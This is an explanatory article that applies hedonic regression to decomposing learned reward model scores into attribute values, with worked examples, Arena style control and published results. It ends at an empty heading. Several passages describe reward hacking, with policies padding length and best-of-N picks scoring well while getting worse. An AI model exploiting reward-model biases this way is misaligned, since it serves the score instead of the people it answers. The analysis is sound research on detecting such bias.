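# Can learned reward functions be broken into additive attribute values?

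## Hedonic prices, learned rewards and what additivity means

Hedonic regression is a statistical method that explains a product's price by its attributes. Nobody sells clean air or a third bedroom apart from a house, so neither has its own price. But houses differ in both, and an economist with data on enough sales can estimate how much each adds to what people pay. Such work dates back to the 1920s. Statistical offices now use the method to adjust consumer price indexes when products improve, and environmental economists use it to put a money value on air quality.

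Researchers have begun to break down the scores used in AI training in the same way. A reward model is a neural network, trained on human or AI judgements, that scores a response to a prompt. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score well. To find out what this training encourages, researchers can try to split the score into separate amounts for attributes such as correctness, length and safety. This gives developers a short list to compare with what they wanted, but the list is accurate only to the extent that the score really is a sum of separate contributions.

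### A house price as a sum

Suppose an economist has a few thousand sales from one city and fits this equation (the numbers are invented):

$$\text{price} = 50 + 2 \times \text{floor area} + 10 \times \text{rooms} + 3 \times \text{air quality}$$

Price is in thousands of dollars, floor area in square metres, and air quality on a scale from 0 to 100. The price of a house with 100 square metres, four rooms and an air score of 60 is 50 + 200 + 40 + 180 = 470, or 470,000 dollars. Floor area, rooms and air quality are the attributes, meaning named, measurable properties. Each coefficient is an implicit price, which is the change in price that goes with one more unit of an attribute while the other measured attributes stay fixed. For example, one more point of air quality goes with a price that is 3,000 dollars higher.

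The 10,000 dollars is the price of an extra room when the other attributes, including floor area, stay the same, as when a wall divides one room into two. A family that builds an extension of 15 square metres gains both a room and floor area, so the equation predicts an increase of 40,000 dollars. If the economist had left out floor area, the coefficient on rooms would have been higher, because houses with more rooms tend to be bigger.

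### Where the price function comes from

The regression by itself does not explain what an implicit price is the price of. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, gave what became the standard account. A product is a bundle $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ of "objectively measured" characteristics, by which Rosen means that all buyers read the same amounts off the same product, however differently they value them. The market attaches a price $p(z)$ to every bundle. A buyer with income $y$ pays $p(z)$ for the house, keeps $x = y - p(z)$ for everything else, and picks the bundle that makes the utility $U(x, z)$ as large as possible. At that bundle

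$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial U / \partial z_i}{\partial U / \partial x}.$$

The left side is the slope of the price function, called the implicit price. The right side is the buyer's marginal valuation, the money the buyer would give up for a little more of attribute $i$. The two are equal because otherwise the buyer would have bought a different house, on a slightly cleaner street if clean air was worth more to them than it cost, or on a slightly dirtier one if it was worth less.

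This argument works only at the bundle the buyer chose. Someone who paid 3,000 dollars for the last point of air quality might pay nearly as much for each of the next ten, or nothing. Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models*, point out that a purchase reveals only one point on a demand curve, and any number of steeper or flatter curves pass through it. Similarly, according to *Panel Data Hedonics*, a single cross-section of prices can recover marginal willingness to pay, but estimates for larger changes are problematic. Even marginal willingness to pay can be recovered only if buyers know what they are buying, can move freely, and can choose any level of each attribute.

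Sellers, like buyers, choose among bundles. Each builder has a lowest acceptable price for each bundle and builds the one whose market price exceeds its cost by the most. The price function is therefore the shared boundary of two families of curves, buyers' bids and sellers' offers, and its shape alone generally isn't enough to identify either family. Rosen notes that it does trace buyers' common valuation if all buyers are alike, and sellers' costs if all sellers are alike.

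In one of Rosen's examples, the market price function has a different shape from every buyer's valuation. Products have a single attribute, quality, and each buyer values every extra unit of it equally, so each buyer's valuation is a straight line. Buyers differ only in the slope of that line. Producers' costs rise with quality and with quantity. In the simplest version, the market price is $p(z) = c z^r$ with $r$ greater than 1, which gets steeper as quality rises and so doesn't describe any buyer's preferences.

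Rosen also saw no reason for the price function to be linear. It would have to be linear if people could untie bundles and repackage them. If two houses of 50 square metres could replace one of 100, nobody would pay more than twice the price of a small one for the large one. Rosen's own example is cars. Two 6-foot cars are not equivalent to a 12-foot car, since nobody can drive both at once. Having a 12-foot car for half the year and a 6-foot car for the other half is not equivalent to having a 9-foot car all year.

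A sum of attribute values can fail even as a description of prices. If clean air adds more to the price of a house with a garden than to that of a flat on a main road, air quality and garden *interact*, and no single coefficient for air fits both homes. If streets with cleaner air also have better schools and the economist has no data on schools, the coefficient for air includes part of the value of this *omitted attribute*. And if every house in the sample had exactly one room per 25 square metres, *identification* would fail, because infinitely many ways of dividing the value between rooms and space would fit the sales equally well, however many sales there were.

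### Reward models

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example from *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models with human feedback, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers a response that explains the scattering of short wavelengths to one that only refers vaguely to physics.

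To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring response $A$ to response $B$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature," two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these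 probabilities, so rewards have no natural zero, and a score of 3 can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

The network is normally a language model with a new last layer, called the reward head. The model processes the prompt and the response, and its internal state at the final token is a list $h(x,y)$ of typically several thousand numbers. The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$.

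Developers can then use the score in more than one way. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, which leaves the language model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of *policy* and is written $\pi$. Training pushes it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

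the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ where training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. If the reward model gives points for length at constant correctness, the policy can gain by writing more, until the penalty outweighs the extra points.

### What "additive" means

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be attributes, with $a_i(x,y)$ the amount of attribute $i$ in response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward is *additive* in these attributes if

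$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \sum_{i} f_i\big(a_i(x,y)\big),$$

so that each term depends on one attribute only. The term $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt and drops out of every comparison. The reward is *linear* if each term is a constant times the attribute, $f_i(a_i) = w_i a_i$. It has *context-dependent weights* if the constants may change with the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \sum_i w_i(x)\, a_i(x,y).$$

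When the weights depend on context, the reward for any one prompt is still a sum, but no single list of attribute values applies to all prompts.

A linear regression of ratings on text features has the same form as the hedonic equation for house prices, and its coefficients correspond to the implicit prices of a house's attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) regressed human ratings of 29,347 responses, on a scale from 1 to 100, on twelve features of the text. It compared only responses to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote each response and the response's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and in the language of refusals and disclaimers with one 2.14 points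 lower. The fit is linear in the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 adds as much to the predicted rating as going from 500 to 1,000. The coefficients are precise, but the features explain only a small part of what people reward. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, needed the more general forms. They fitted a utility function to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses. The function is a sum of terms for accuracy, length, formatting and other features, and the accuracy term is a curve whose shape they estimated from the votes. For a user with average tastes, a response with a perfect accuracy score of 10 beats an otherwise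 identical one scoring 7 only 57% of the time, while a 7 beats a 3 73% of the time. A constant weight per point of accuracy would miss that an extra point adds less utility at higher scores. The weights also vary with the prompt and the user.

A reward is not additive when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives the example of a knife and a fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone. G. E. Moore called such wholes "organic unities" in 1903. Similarly, a confident tone might raise a response's reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, in which case confidence has no value independent of correctness.

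Under the Bradley–Terry model, additivity is a property of the rewards and is not directly visible in the winning percentages. Suppose an attribute always adds exactly 1 to the reward. It raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but if the response already wins 73% of the time, it raises that chance only to 88%. Someone looking only at the percentages could easily mistake the smaller gain for an interaction between attributes.

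Additivity of a reward is also a stronger condition than additivity of a ranking. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. If at least three attributes matter, and leaving aside a technical condition, an additive function can represent a complete and transitive ranking exactly when the ranking is *strongly separable*, meaning that the order of two options never depends on the attribute values they share. For example, a reward that is the product of three positive attributes is not additive, but its logarithm is additive and gives the same ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm cannot simply replace the reward, because the gaps between rewards determine the choice probabilities. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the ranking, while reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the gaps.

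### Every reward is additive in some attributes

All these definitions depend on a given list of attributes. If the list can be chosen freely, any reward function is additive, because its only attribute can be the reward itself, $a_1(x,y) = r(x,y)$. The reward is then a sum with one term, and it is linear in that attribute.

In *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that the value of a thing is always the sum of the values of its features. He considers an apparent counterexample, in which someone likes cycling and likes music but dislikes the two together. Schwarz replies that this person must also care about being able to concentrate on what they are doing. Once concentration is included, the values add up again. He acknowledges that a repair of this kind is always available and that the additive view fits any assignment of value. He therefore regards the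 view as a constraint on how to think about value rather than a substantive claim.

That may be a good policy for someone working out what ultimately matters to them, but it is useless for predicting a reward model's scores, because every failed prediction becomes a new attribute. Ten yes-or-no attributes have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and an arbitrary reward can assign each its own number. An additive reward needs only eleven numbers, a baseline and one increment per attribute, and these also determine its value on combinations nobody has seen yet. If the analyst may also count "correct and short" as an attribute, and "correct, short and polite", and so on through every combination, the sum again has 1,024 terms and can fit any reward. So the claim that a reward is additive has content only if the attributes are fixed before the analyst looks at how well they fit. The attributes used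 to explain house prices easily meet this condition, because a surveyor can measure floor area without knowing what the house sold for.

The weights must also be restricted. If $w_i$ can vary with the response as well as the prompt, setting $w_1(x,y) = r(x,y)/a_1(x,y)$ reproduces any reward from a single attribute, as long as that attribute is never zero.

Two kinds of additivity follow from the design of a reward model, and both are separate from the claim that its reward is a sum of attribute values. First, every reward model with a linear head is exactly linear in the numbers that make up its internal state. But those numbers have no agreed names, and the network computes them from the whole text, so a single number may already contain an interaction between correctness and length. Second, the score can be divided into shares from the model's components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*,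 did this for two reward models, using the weights of the head, and found that a component's share of the score did not predict how much the component mattered causally.

Other reward models are sums of named scores by design. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes one that averages five rubric scores, so each score $s_k$ contributes $s_k/5$ to the reward. The older ArmoRM combines 19 attribute scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The last step in both models is transparent, but each score is a learned function of the text, and a score labelled "helpfulness" may also rise with length. The average of five scores is therefore additive in those scores, but it could still depend on length and correctness in any way.

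The list of attributes can also go wrong by naming the same thing more than once. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has someone compare a small, central, expensive flat with a larger, cheaper one in the suburbs. With points for location, size and cost, the suburban flat wins by 0 to −2. The person then adds a short commute and a later start in the morning, each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the suburban one. Now the central flat wins by 0 to −2, although neither flat has changed, because the two new attributes count good location again.

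### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

A response, like a house, is a bundle of attributes. Rosen did not expect prices to be linear in attributes because buyers cannot take bundles apart and recombine them. The same reasoning applies to rewards, since a reader cannot combine the accuracy of one response with the brevity of another, or make a correct answer from two half-correct ones. An attribute's implicit price is still a slope with the other attributes held fixed, and it is still local, so a value for length estimated on answers of 50 to 500 words is poor evidence about answers of 5,000 words.

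A house price balances what buyers will pay against what building costs, whereas a learned reward comes from annotators' choices, which involve no seller and no production costs. This makes the analysis easier in one respect, because there are no supply effects to separate out. But without a market, the argument that gave implicit prices their meaning no longer applies. A house buyer chose from a whole range of bundles and paid for the choice, but an annotator picks one of two responses and pays nothing, so the link between the slope of the reward and anyone's valuation depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert doubts that preferences are stable enough to support this assumption, because they drift during labelling and depend on framing. The single score also reflects the annotator's culture and the design of the interface, along with the quality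 of the response.

The biggest difference between hedonic prices and learned rewards is that prices adjust when people act on them. If buyers overpay for bedrooms, builders supply more bedrooms and the premium falls, but a reward model that overvalues length keeps overvaluing it at the same rate however much length the policy supplies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which one model stood in for the true reward and an imperfect reward model was trained on its verdicts. As best-of-N sampling picked the response with the highest imperfect score from more and more candidates, the true reward of that response eventually fell. Correcting the value placed on one attribute may not be enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated features that are only loosely connected with quality, and correcting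 for one shifts the optimisation pressure to the others.

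## Choosing attributes and fitting the additive model

To estimate the value of each attribute of a text, an analyst needs a list of attributes, a score for each response on each attribute, and a record of which responses people preferred. Fitting the model then takes a few lines of code. Choosing and scoring the attributes is the hard part, because a regression will produce a coefficient for any column of numbers, whether or not the column measures what its name suggests.

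### From attributes to exchange rates

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a way to draw up the list of attributes. Their method applies to agents in general, and their main example is driving. A designer writes down every objective, asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until no more basic objectives turn up. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time. The designer then chooses a measurement for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Finally, the designer draws a graph of which measurements cause which, and may drop any measurement whose direct causes the list already covers.

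Dropping an attribute changes what the remaining coefficients mean. Suppose the number of examples in a response largely determines its length, so the analyst drops length. The coefficient on examples then includes how much readers like or dislike the extra words, just as the price of a room rose in the housing example when the economist left out floor area. That coefficient is appropriate for deciding whether to add an example, but not for finding out whether readers like examples for their own sake.

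With the list settled, the procedure has four steps:

1. Score every attribute for both responses in each pair.
2. Subtract the scores of response B from those of response A.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from these differences.
4. Divide one coefficient by another to get an exchange rate.

The third step fits the equation

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big[a_i(x,A) - a_i(x,B)\big]\Big),$$

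which is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. The regression has no constant term, because a constant would stand for a habit of preferring whichever response comes first. If annotators do have that habit, the analyst should add one.

Each coefficient is in log-odds per unit of the attribute, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ratio $w_i/w_j$ is the amount of attribute $j$ that makes up for losing one unit of attribute $i$. Ratios are better than coefficients for comparing groups of annotators. If one group chooses more erratically than another, all its coefficients will be closer to zero, but the ratios can be the same. As Shi and Knox put it, only the direction of the weight vector matters for the ranking.

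Shi and Knox instead collect preferences by constructing hypothetical pairs. Each question roughly halves the set of weights that fit the earlier answers, so a few attributes need few questions. The answers can never contradict each other, because some weights fit whichever answer a person gives. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it means the procedure produces weights even for a person whose preferences fit no weighted sum. To find out whether the sum is wrong, an analyst needs some pairs whose answers could contradict it.

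### A worked example

Suppose the attributes are correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and length in hundreds of words. A 3 means that a response is mostly accurate with a little missing, and a 4 that it is completely correct. Annotators judge 300 pairs of three kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Response A | Response B | Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
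| correctness 4, 200 words | correctness 3, 200 words | +1 | 0 | 73 of 100 |
| correctness 3, 300 words | correctness 3, 200 words | 0 | +1 | 62 of 100 |
| correctness 4, 200 words | correctness 3, 500 words | +1 | −3 | 38 of 100 |

The first row alone gives correctness a value of $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$ per step, and the second gives length a value of $\ln(62/38) = 0.49$ per hundred words. If the reward is linear, the log-odds in the third row should be about $0.99 - 3 \times 0.49 = -0.48$, which corresponds to a 38% chance of preferring A and matches the table. If the table had shown 60% instead, no pair of coefficients would have fitted all three rows.

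A logistic regression on all 300 choices gives coefficients of 0.99 per step of correctness (standard error 0.21) and 0.49 per hundred words (standard error 0.09). The ratio is 2.01, so one step of correctness is worth about 200 words.

The ratio needs its own error bar. Writing $R$ for the ratio, $w_c$ for the correctness coefficient and $w_\ell$ for the length coefficient, the usual approximation is

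$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx \frac{1}{|w_\ell|}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w_c) - 2R\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, w_\ell) + R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_\ell)}.$$

The covariance here is 0.014, which makes the standard error 0.32, or 32 words. The 95% interval runs from roughly 140 to 260 words. With 30 pairs in about the same proportions, the interval for the length coefficient would run from −0.07 to 1.06. That includes zero, so the exchange rate would have no upper limit, because if readers don't care about length, no number of words makes up for a mistake. Error bars should usually be wider than the formula gives, because many pairs share a prompt or an annotator and are not independent. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs accounts for the shared prompts.

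Many analysts first divide each attribute by its standard deviation, so that coefficients for attributes in different units become comparable. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.2 steps and 150 words. The standardised coefficients are then 1.19 and 0.74, and their ratio is 1.6. This means that 1.2 steps are worth 1.6 standard deviations of length, or about 240 words, which is again 200 words per step, not 160. Standardised coefficients also depend on the pool of responses. Adding some very long responses raises the standardised coefficient for length, even if readers value each word the same as before.

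The figure of 200 words per step also depends on the assumption that all steps have equal value and all words have equal value, but the data contain only the step from 3 to 4 and lengths from 200 to 500 words.

To decompose an existing reward model rather than annotators' choices, the analyst can skip the logistic function. The reward model outputs a number for each response, so the analyst can fit an ordinary linear regression of score differences on attribute differences. This needs far fewer pairs, since a score difference carries more information than a binary choice.

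### Attributes that people score

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), researchers at NVIDIA had people score the attributes. At least three annotators rated each of 21,362 responses, two per prompt, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language, and verbosity. NVIDIA then trained language models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters to predict the five ratings. The larger one became Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its reward is a weighted sum of its five predictions, with the same weights for every prompt.

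| Attribute | Correlation with rated helpfulness | Weight in the 340B model | Weight in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

The paper prints the 0.30 as "0, 3", evidently a typo. In the 340B model, one step of correctness offsets 2.2 steps of verbosity (0.74/0.33).

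Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They did not fit the weights to anyone's choices in HelpSteer2, so the weights should not be read as what the annotators valued. To train policies with the 70B model, they kept the same weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but set the weights on complexity and verbosity to zero, although verbosity had a negative weight in the evaluation. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) explicitly treats the mix of HelpSteer2 attributes as a choice. It defines many different targets and measures how well a model can steer towards each.

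The sum also counts correctness twice, the same problem as in the first section's example of the two flats. The annotation guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating, which already includes correctness. This overlap may be why the two models weight the attributes so differently, although both learned from the same ratings. Helpfulness gets 41% of the weight of correctness in one model and 81% in the other.

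HelpSteer2 also shows how much an attribute's apparent importance depends on the responses being rated. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.635 in the original HelpSteer dataset, but at only 0.498 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models, which nearly always write coherently; the average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4. Readers may dislike incoherence as much as before, but that can't be seen in a dataset with so few incoherent responses.

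### Attributes that a language model scores

Human ratings are expensive, and a language model can score any attribute an analyst can describe. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote 13 questions, such as whether a reply is factually correct or easy to read, and had a language model answer each with a number from 1 to 10. They added length in tokens (word fragments), standardised all 14 features, took the difference between the two replies in each pair, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They did this twice on the same conversations between people and an AI assistant, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from the smaller Flan-T5-XL. In the table, a higher score is better for every feature except length, where it means a longer reply.

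| Feature | Coefficient with GPT-3.5 scores | Coefficient with Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
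| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the coefficients as generally consistent between the fits using GPT-3.5's and Flan-T5's scores, except for a few features. The coefficient for considering the context is ten times as large in one fit as in the other, and the coefficient for readability changes sign. Both fits used the same annotators and the same choices, so the difference must come from the scores. Even features with similar coefficients in both fits trade off at different rates. One standard deviation of factual correctness is worth 1.9 standard deviations of length with GPT-3.5's scores and 3.0 with Flan-T5's.

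Most of the features correlate positively with one another, because a good reply tends to score well on everything. That makes single coefficients hard to interpret. For example, "readable" and "easy to understand" are nearly synonyms, but with Flan-T5's scores their coefficients are −0.120 and 0.124, respectively. The two coefficients nearly cancel and make sense only together, so the negative one is not evidence that people dislike readable text.

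### Attributes that a program counts

Length and formatting need no judge at all. The best-known regression of this kind adjusts the rankings on Arena, the voting website. In 2024 the site was still Chatbot Arena, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran it, added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big).$$

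Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models, and $z_s$ is the difference in a style feature. LMSYS estimated the $\gamma_s$ to remove the effect of style and rank the models by what was left, whereas an economist doing a hedonic study wants the attribute prices themselves. With style controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

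The style difference $z_s$ is relative. It is a normalised version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, where $f$ is the token count or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. A response of 300 tokens against one of 200 gives a ratio of 0.2, while 3,000 against 2,900 gives 0.017. The same 100-token difference therefore adds almost twelve times as much to the predicted log-odds in the first case. A regression with this feature cannot produce a fixed rate such as "200 words per step", but such a rate would probably be unrealistic.

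LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, repeated the fit with emoji and tone as extra features. (LMArena was the company that grew out of the project, and it now goes by Arena.)

| Style feature | August 2024, all four | August 2024, formatting only | April 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
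| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that one normalised unit of extra length raises an even chance of winning to 56%. Formatting matters much less. In the middle column, which leaves length out of the regression, the coefficient on lists is more than three times as large because responses with lists tend to be long.

Tone had a small effect compared with length. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. It was higher for a very negative tone, at −0.003, and Arena suggests this is because some users ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, that coefficient averages over prompts where users want rudeness and prompts where they don't.

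The approach is still in use. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, includes the style features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a competing leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more additive terms in May 2026, when it began to count votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. The terms account for users' bias in those battles towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Neither bias is a property of the response, but omitting either could have distorted the other coefficients.

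The strengths $\beta$ account for everything constant about a language model, including its average accuracy, but not for differences between responses from the same model. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation may make the response both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes some of the explanation's effect. LMSYS calls the analysis observational for this reason and names randomised trials as the next step.

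### Attributes that a network learns to score

A concept bottleneck is a network that turns its input into a few named scores and computes its output from those scores alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model of this type with ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and readability. GPT-4o provided the training labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. Because these labels cost money, the method is active, meaning that each round it selects the labels predicted to reduce the model's uncertainty most. This improved the concept scores faster than buying labels at random, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

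The weights on the ten concepts depend on the prompt, so there is no single list of them to report. A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show whether human preferences are additive, however well the model predicts the preference labels. Laguna and colleagues computed those labels as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten judgements, to keep the final model interpretable, so the labels are additive by construction.

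Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, went back to fixed weights. They trained a network to score responses on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping by race or gender, using ratings by a larger language model as labels. They noticed that rules with widely scattered ratings were worse at picking out the response that people preferred. On one dataset the correlation between a rule's accuracy and the entropy of its ratings, a measure of scatter, was −0.96. So they set the weight of rule $k$ from its entropy $H_k$ alone:

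$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

A rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. These weights measure how reliable a score is rather than how much people care about the rule. Annotators might care most about privacy, but it would still get a low weight if the language model rated it erratically. High entropy is also an imperfect sign of unreliability, because ratings spread evenly over the whole scale have the highest possible entropy even if the better response always gets the higher rating. Li and colleagues' supporting theorem covers only rules that fail to rate better responses higher, and such rules deserve no weight whatever their entropy.

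### How much accuracy an additive model gives up

In the worked example, an analyst with exactly the right coefficients would predict A in the first two rows and B in the third. Those predictions are correct for 73 + 62 + 62 = 197 of the 300 choices, or 66%. No model could do better, because the annotators disagree with each other. An additive model's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the accuracy of an unrestricted reward model on the same pairs.

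The published comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the sum, but don't quite do so. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 92.0% on RewardBench in June 2024, the best result at the time, and the 70B version scored 88.8%. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that predicting several attributes worked better than training on pairwise choices because it separated helpfulness from length. The same 70B base model reached only 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, an older set of pairwise choices, but the data differed as well as the method. Li and colleagues warn that searching for weights on the benchmark risks leaking the answers into the model. With five weights and almost 3,000 pairs, the inflation is probably small, but 92.0% is not a result on unseen data. On an optional group of older preference datasets, the 340B model scored 67.4%, against 78.2% for a model from the company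 Cohere. Wang and colleagues suspect that competitors had trained on the matching training sets.

Go and colleagues held the data fixed and evaluated each reward model by the responses it chose rather than by its accuracy. Each model picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and Claude 2 judged whether the pick beat a random one.

| Reward model | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, forum questions |
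|---|---|---|
| Additive, GPT-3.5 scores | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Additive, Flan-T5 scores | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Unrestricted, same data | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Unrestricted, much more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

With equal data, the additive models beat the unrestricted model. Their lead was clear on the conversations, but on the forum questions the lead with Flan-T5 scores was within the margin of error. A few hundred pairs can be enough to fit 14 coefficients, but a network with three billion parameters can overfit a sample of that size. Much of the additive models' advantage disappears when the unrestricted model has more data, as the last row shows. On the conversations, it then beat the additive model with Flan-T5 scores by nine percentage points and roughly matched the one with GPT-3.5 scores.

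More recent evidence also suggests that a sum of rich scores loses little or nothing on benchmarks like RewardBench, but that a sum of surface features misses most of the predictable variation. Li and colleagues report that their fixed sum of ten rules beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the safety part of RewardBench. The twelve text features in the 2026 regression by Chen, Zheng and Zhu raised the explained variation in ratings by only about six percentage points.

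This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single rich score can account for most of the additive model's performance. Flan-T5's rating of helpfulness achieved a win rate of 0.707 on its own, against 0.742 for all 14 features. To measure what is lost by adding the scores, an analyst can fit three models to the same pairs: an unrestricted reward model on the text, a flexible model such as a small neural network on the attribute scores, and the additive model on those scores. The gap between the first two measures what the scores leave out, and the gap between the last two measures what the sum leaves out, including curved effects and any interactions. Product terms can help locate the interactions.

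### Why good prediction doesn't validate the coefficients

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 and almost the same spread. If the differences within pairs follow a normal distribution with the same correlation, a reward that depends on helpfulness alone and one that weights both attributes equally would rank only about 5% of pairs differently. Most of those pairs are close calls, where annotators choose nearly at random, so the difference in accuracy would be even smaller. It would therefore be hard to distinguish the two rewards by their benchmark scores, even though one gives correctness no separate weight and the other gives it half the total.

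A correlation of 0.943 makes each coefficient's standard error three times as large as it would be with uncorrelated attributes, which warns readers that the weights are imprecise. But the papers that report the Nemotron weights and the 14 features print their weights without error bars, so readers of those tables don't get this warning.

Noise in the scores causes a different error. It biases the coefficients, and even a million pairs would shrink the standard errors without removing the bias. Suppose people care about correctness and not at all about length, the two have a correlation of 0.5 because longer answers are more often right, and 30% of the variation in the correctness scores is random error. A linear regression of the true reward on both attributes, in units of their true standard deviations, then gives correctness a coefficient of 0.64 instead of 1, and length 0.18 instead of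 0. Length gets a positive coefficient because it carries some information about correctness that is missing from the noisy score.

Giving length some weight improves the regression's predictions when the correctness score is unreliable. But a developer who read 0.18 as the value of length would expect people to reward padding, and in this example they wouldn't. This problem is smaller for attributes that people can score consistently. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence.

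Pairs in which the correlated attributes diverge provide most of the information about the coefficients. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so annotators rated few responses as helpful but incorrect or correct but unhelpful. An analyst can write such responses on purpose, as in the third row of the worked example, which compares a correct short answer with a flawed long one.

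## Testing for interactions

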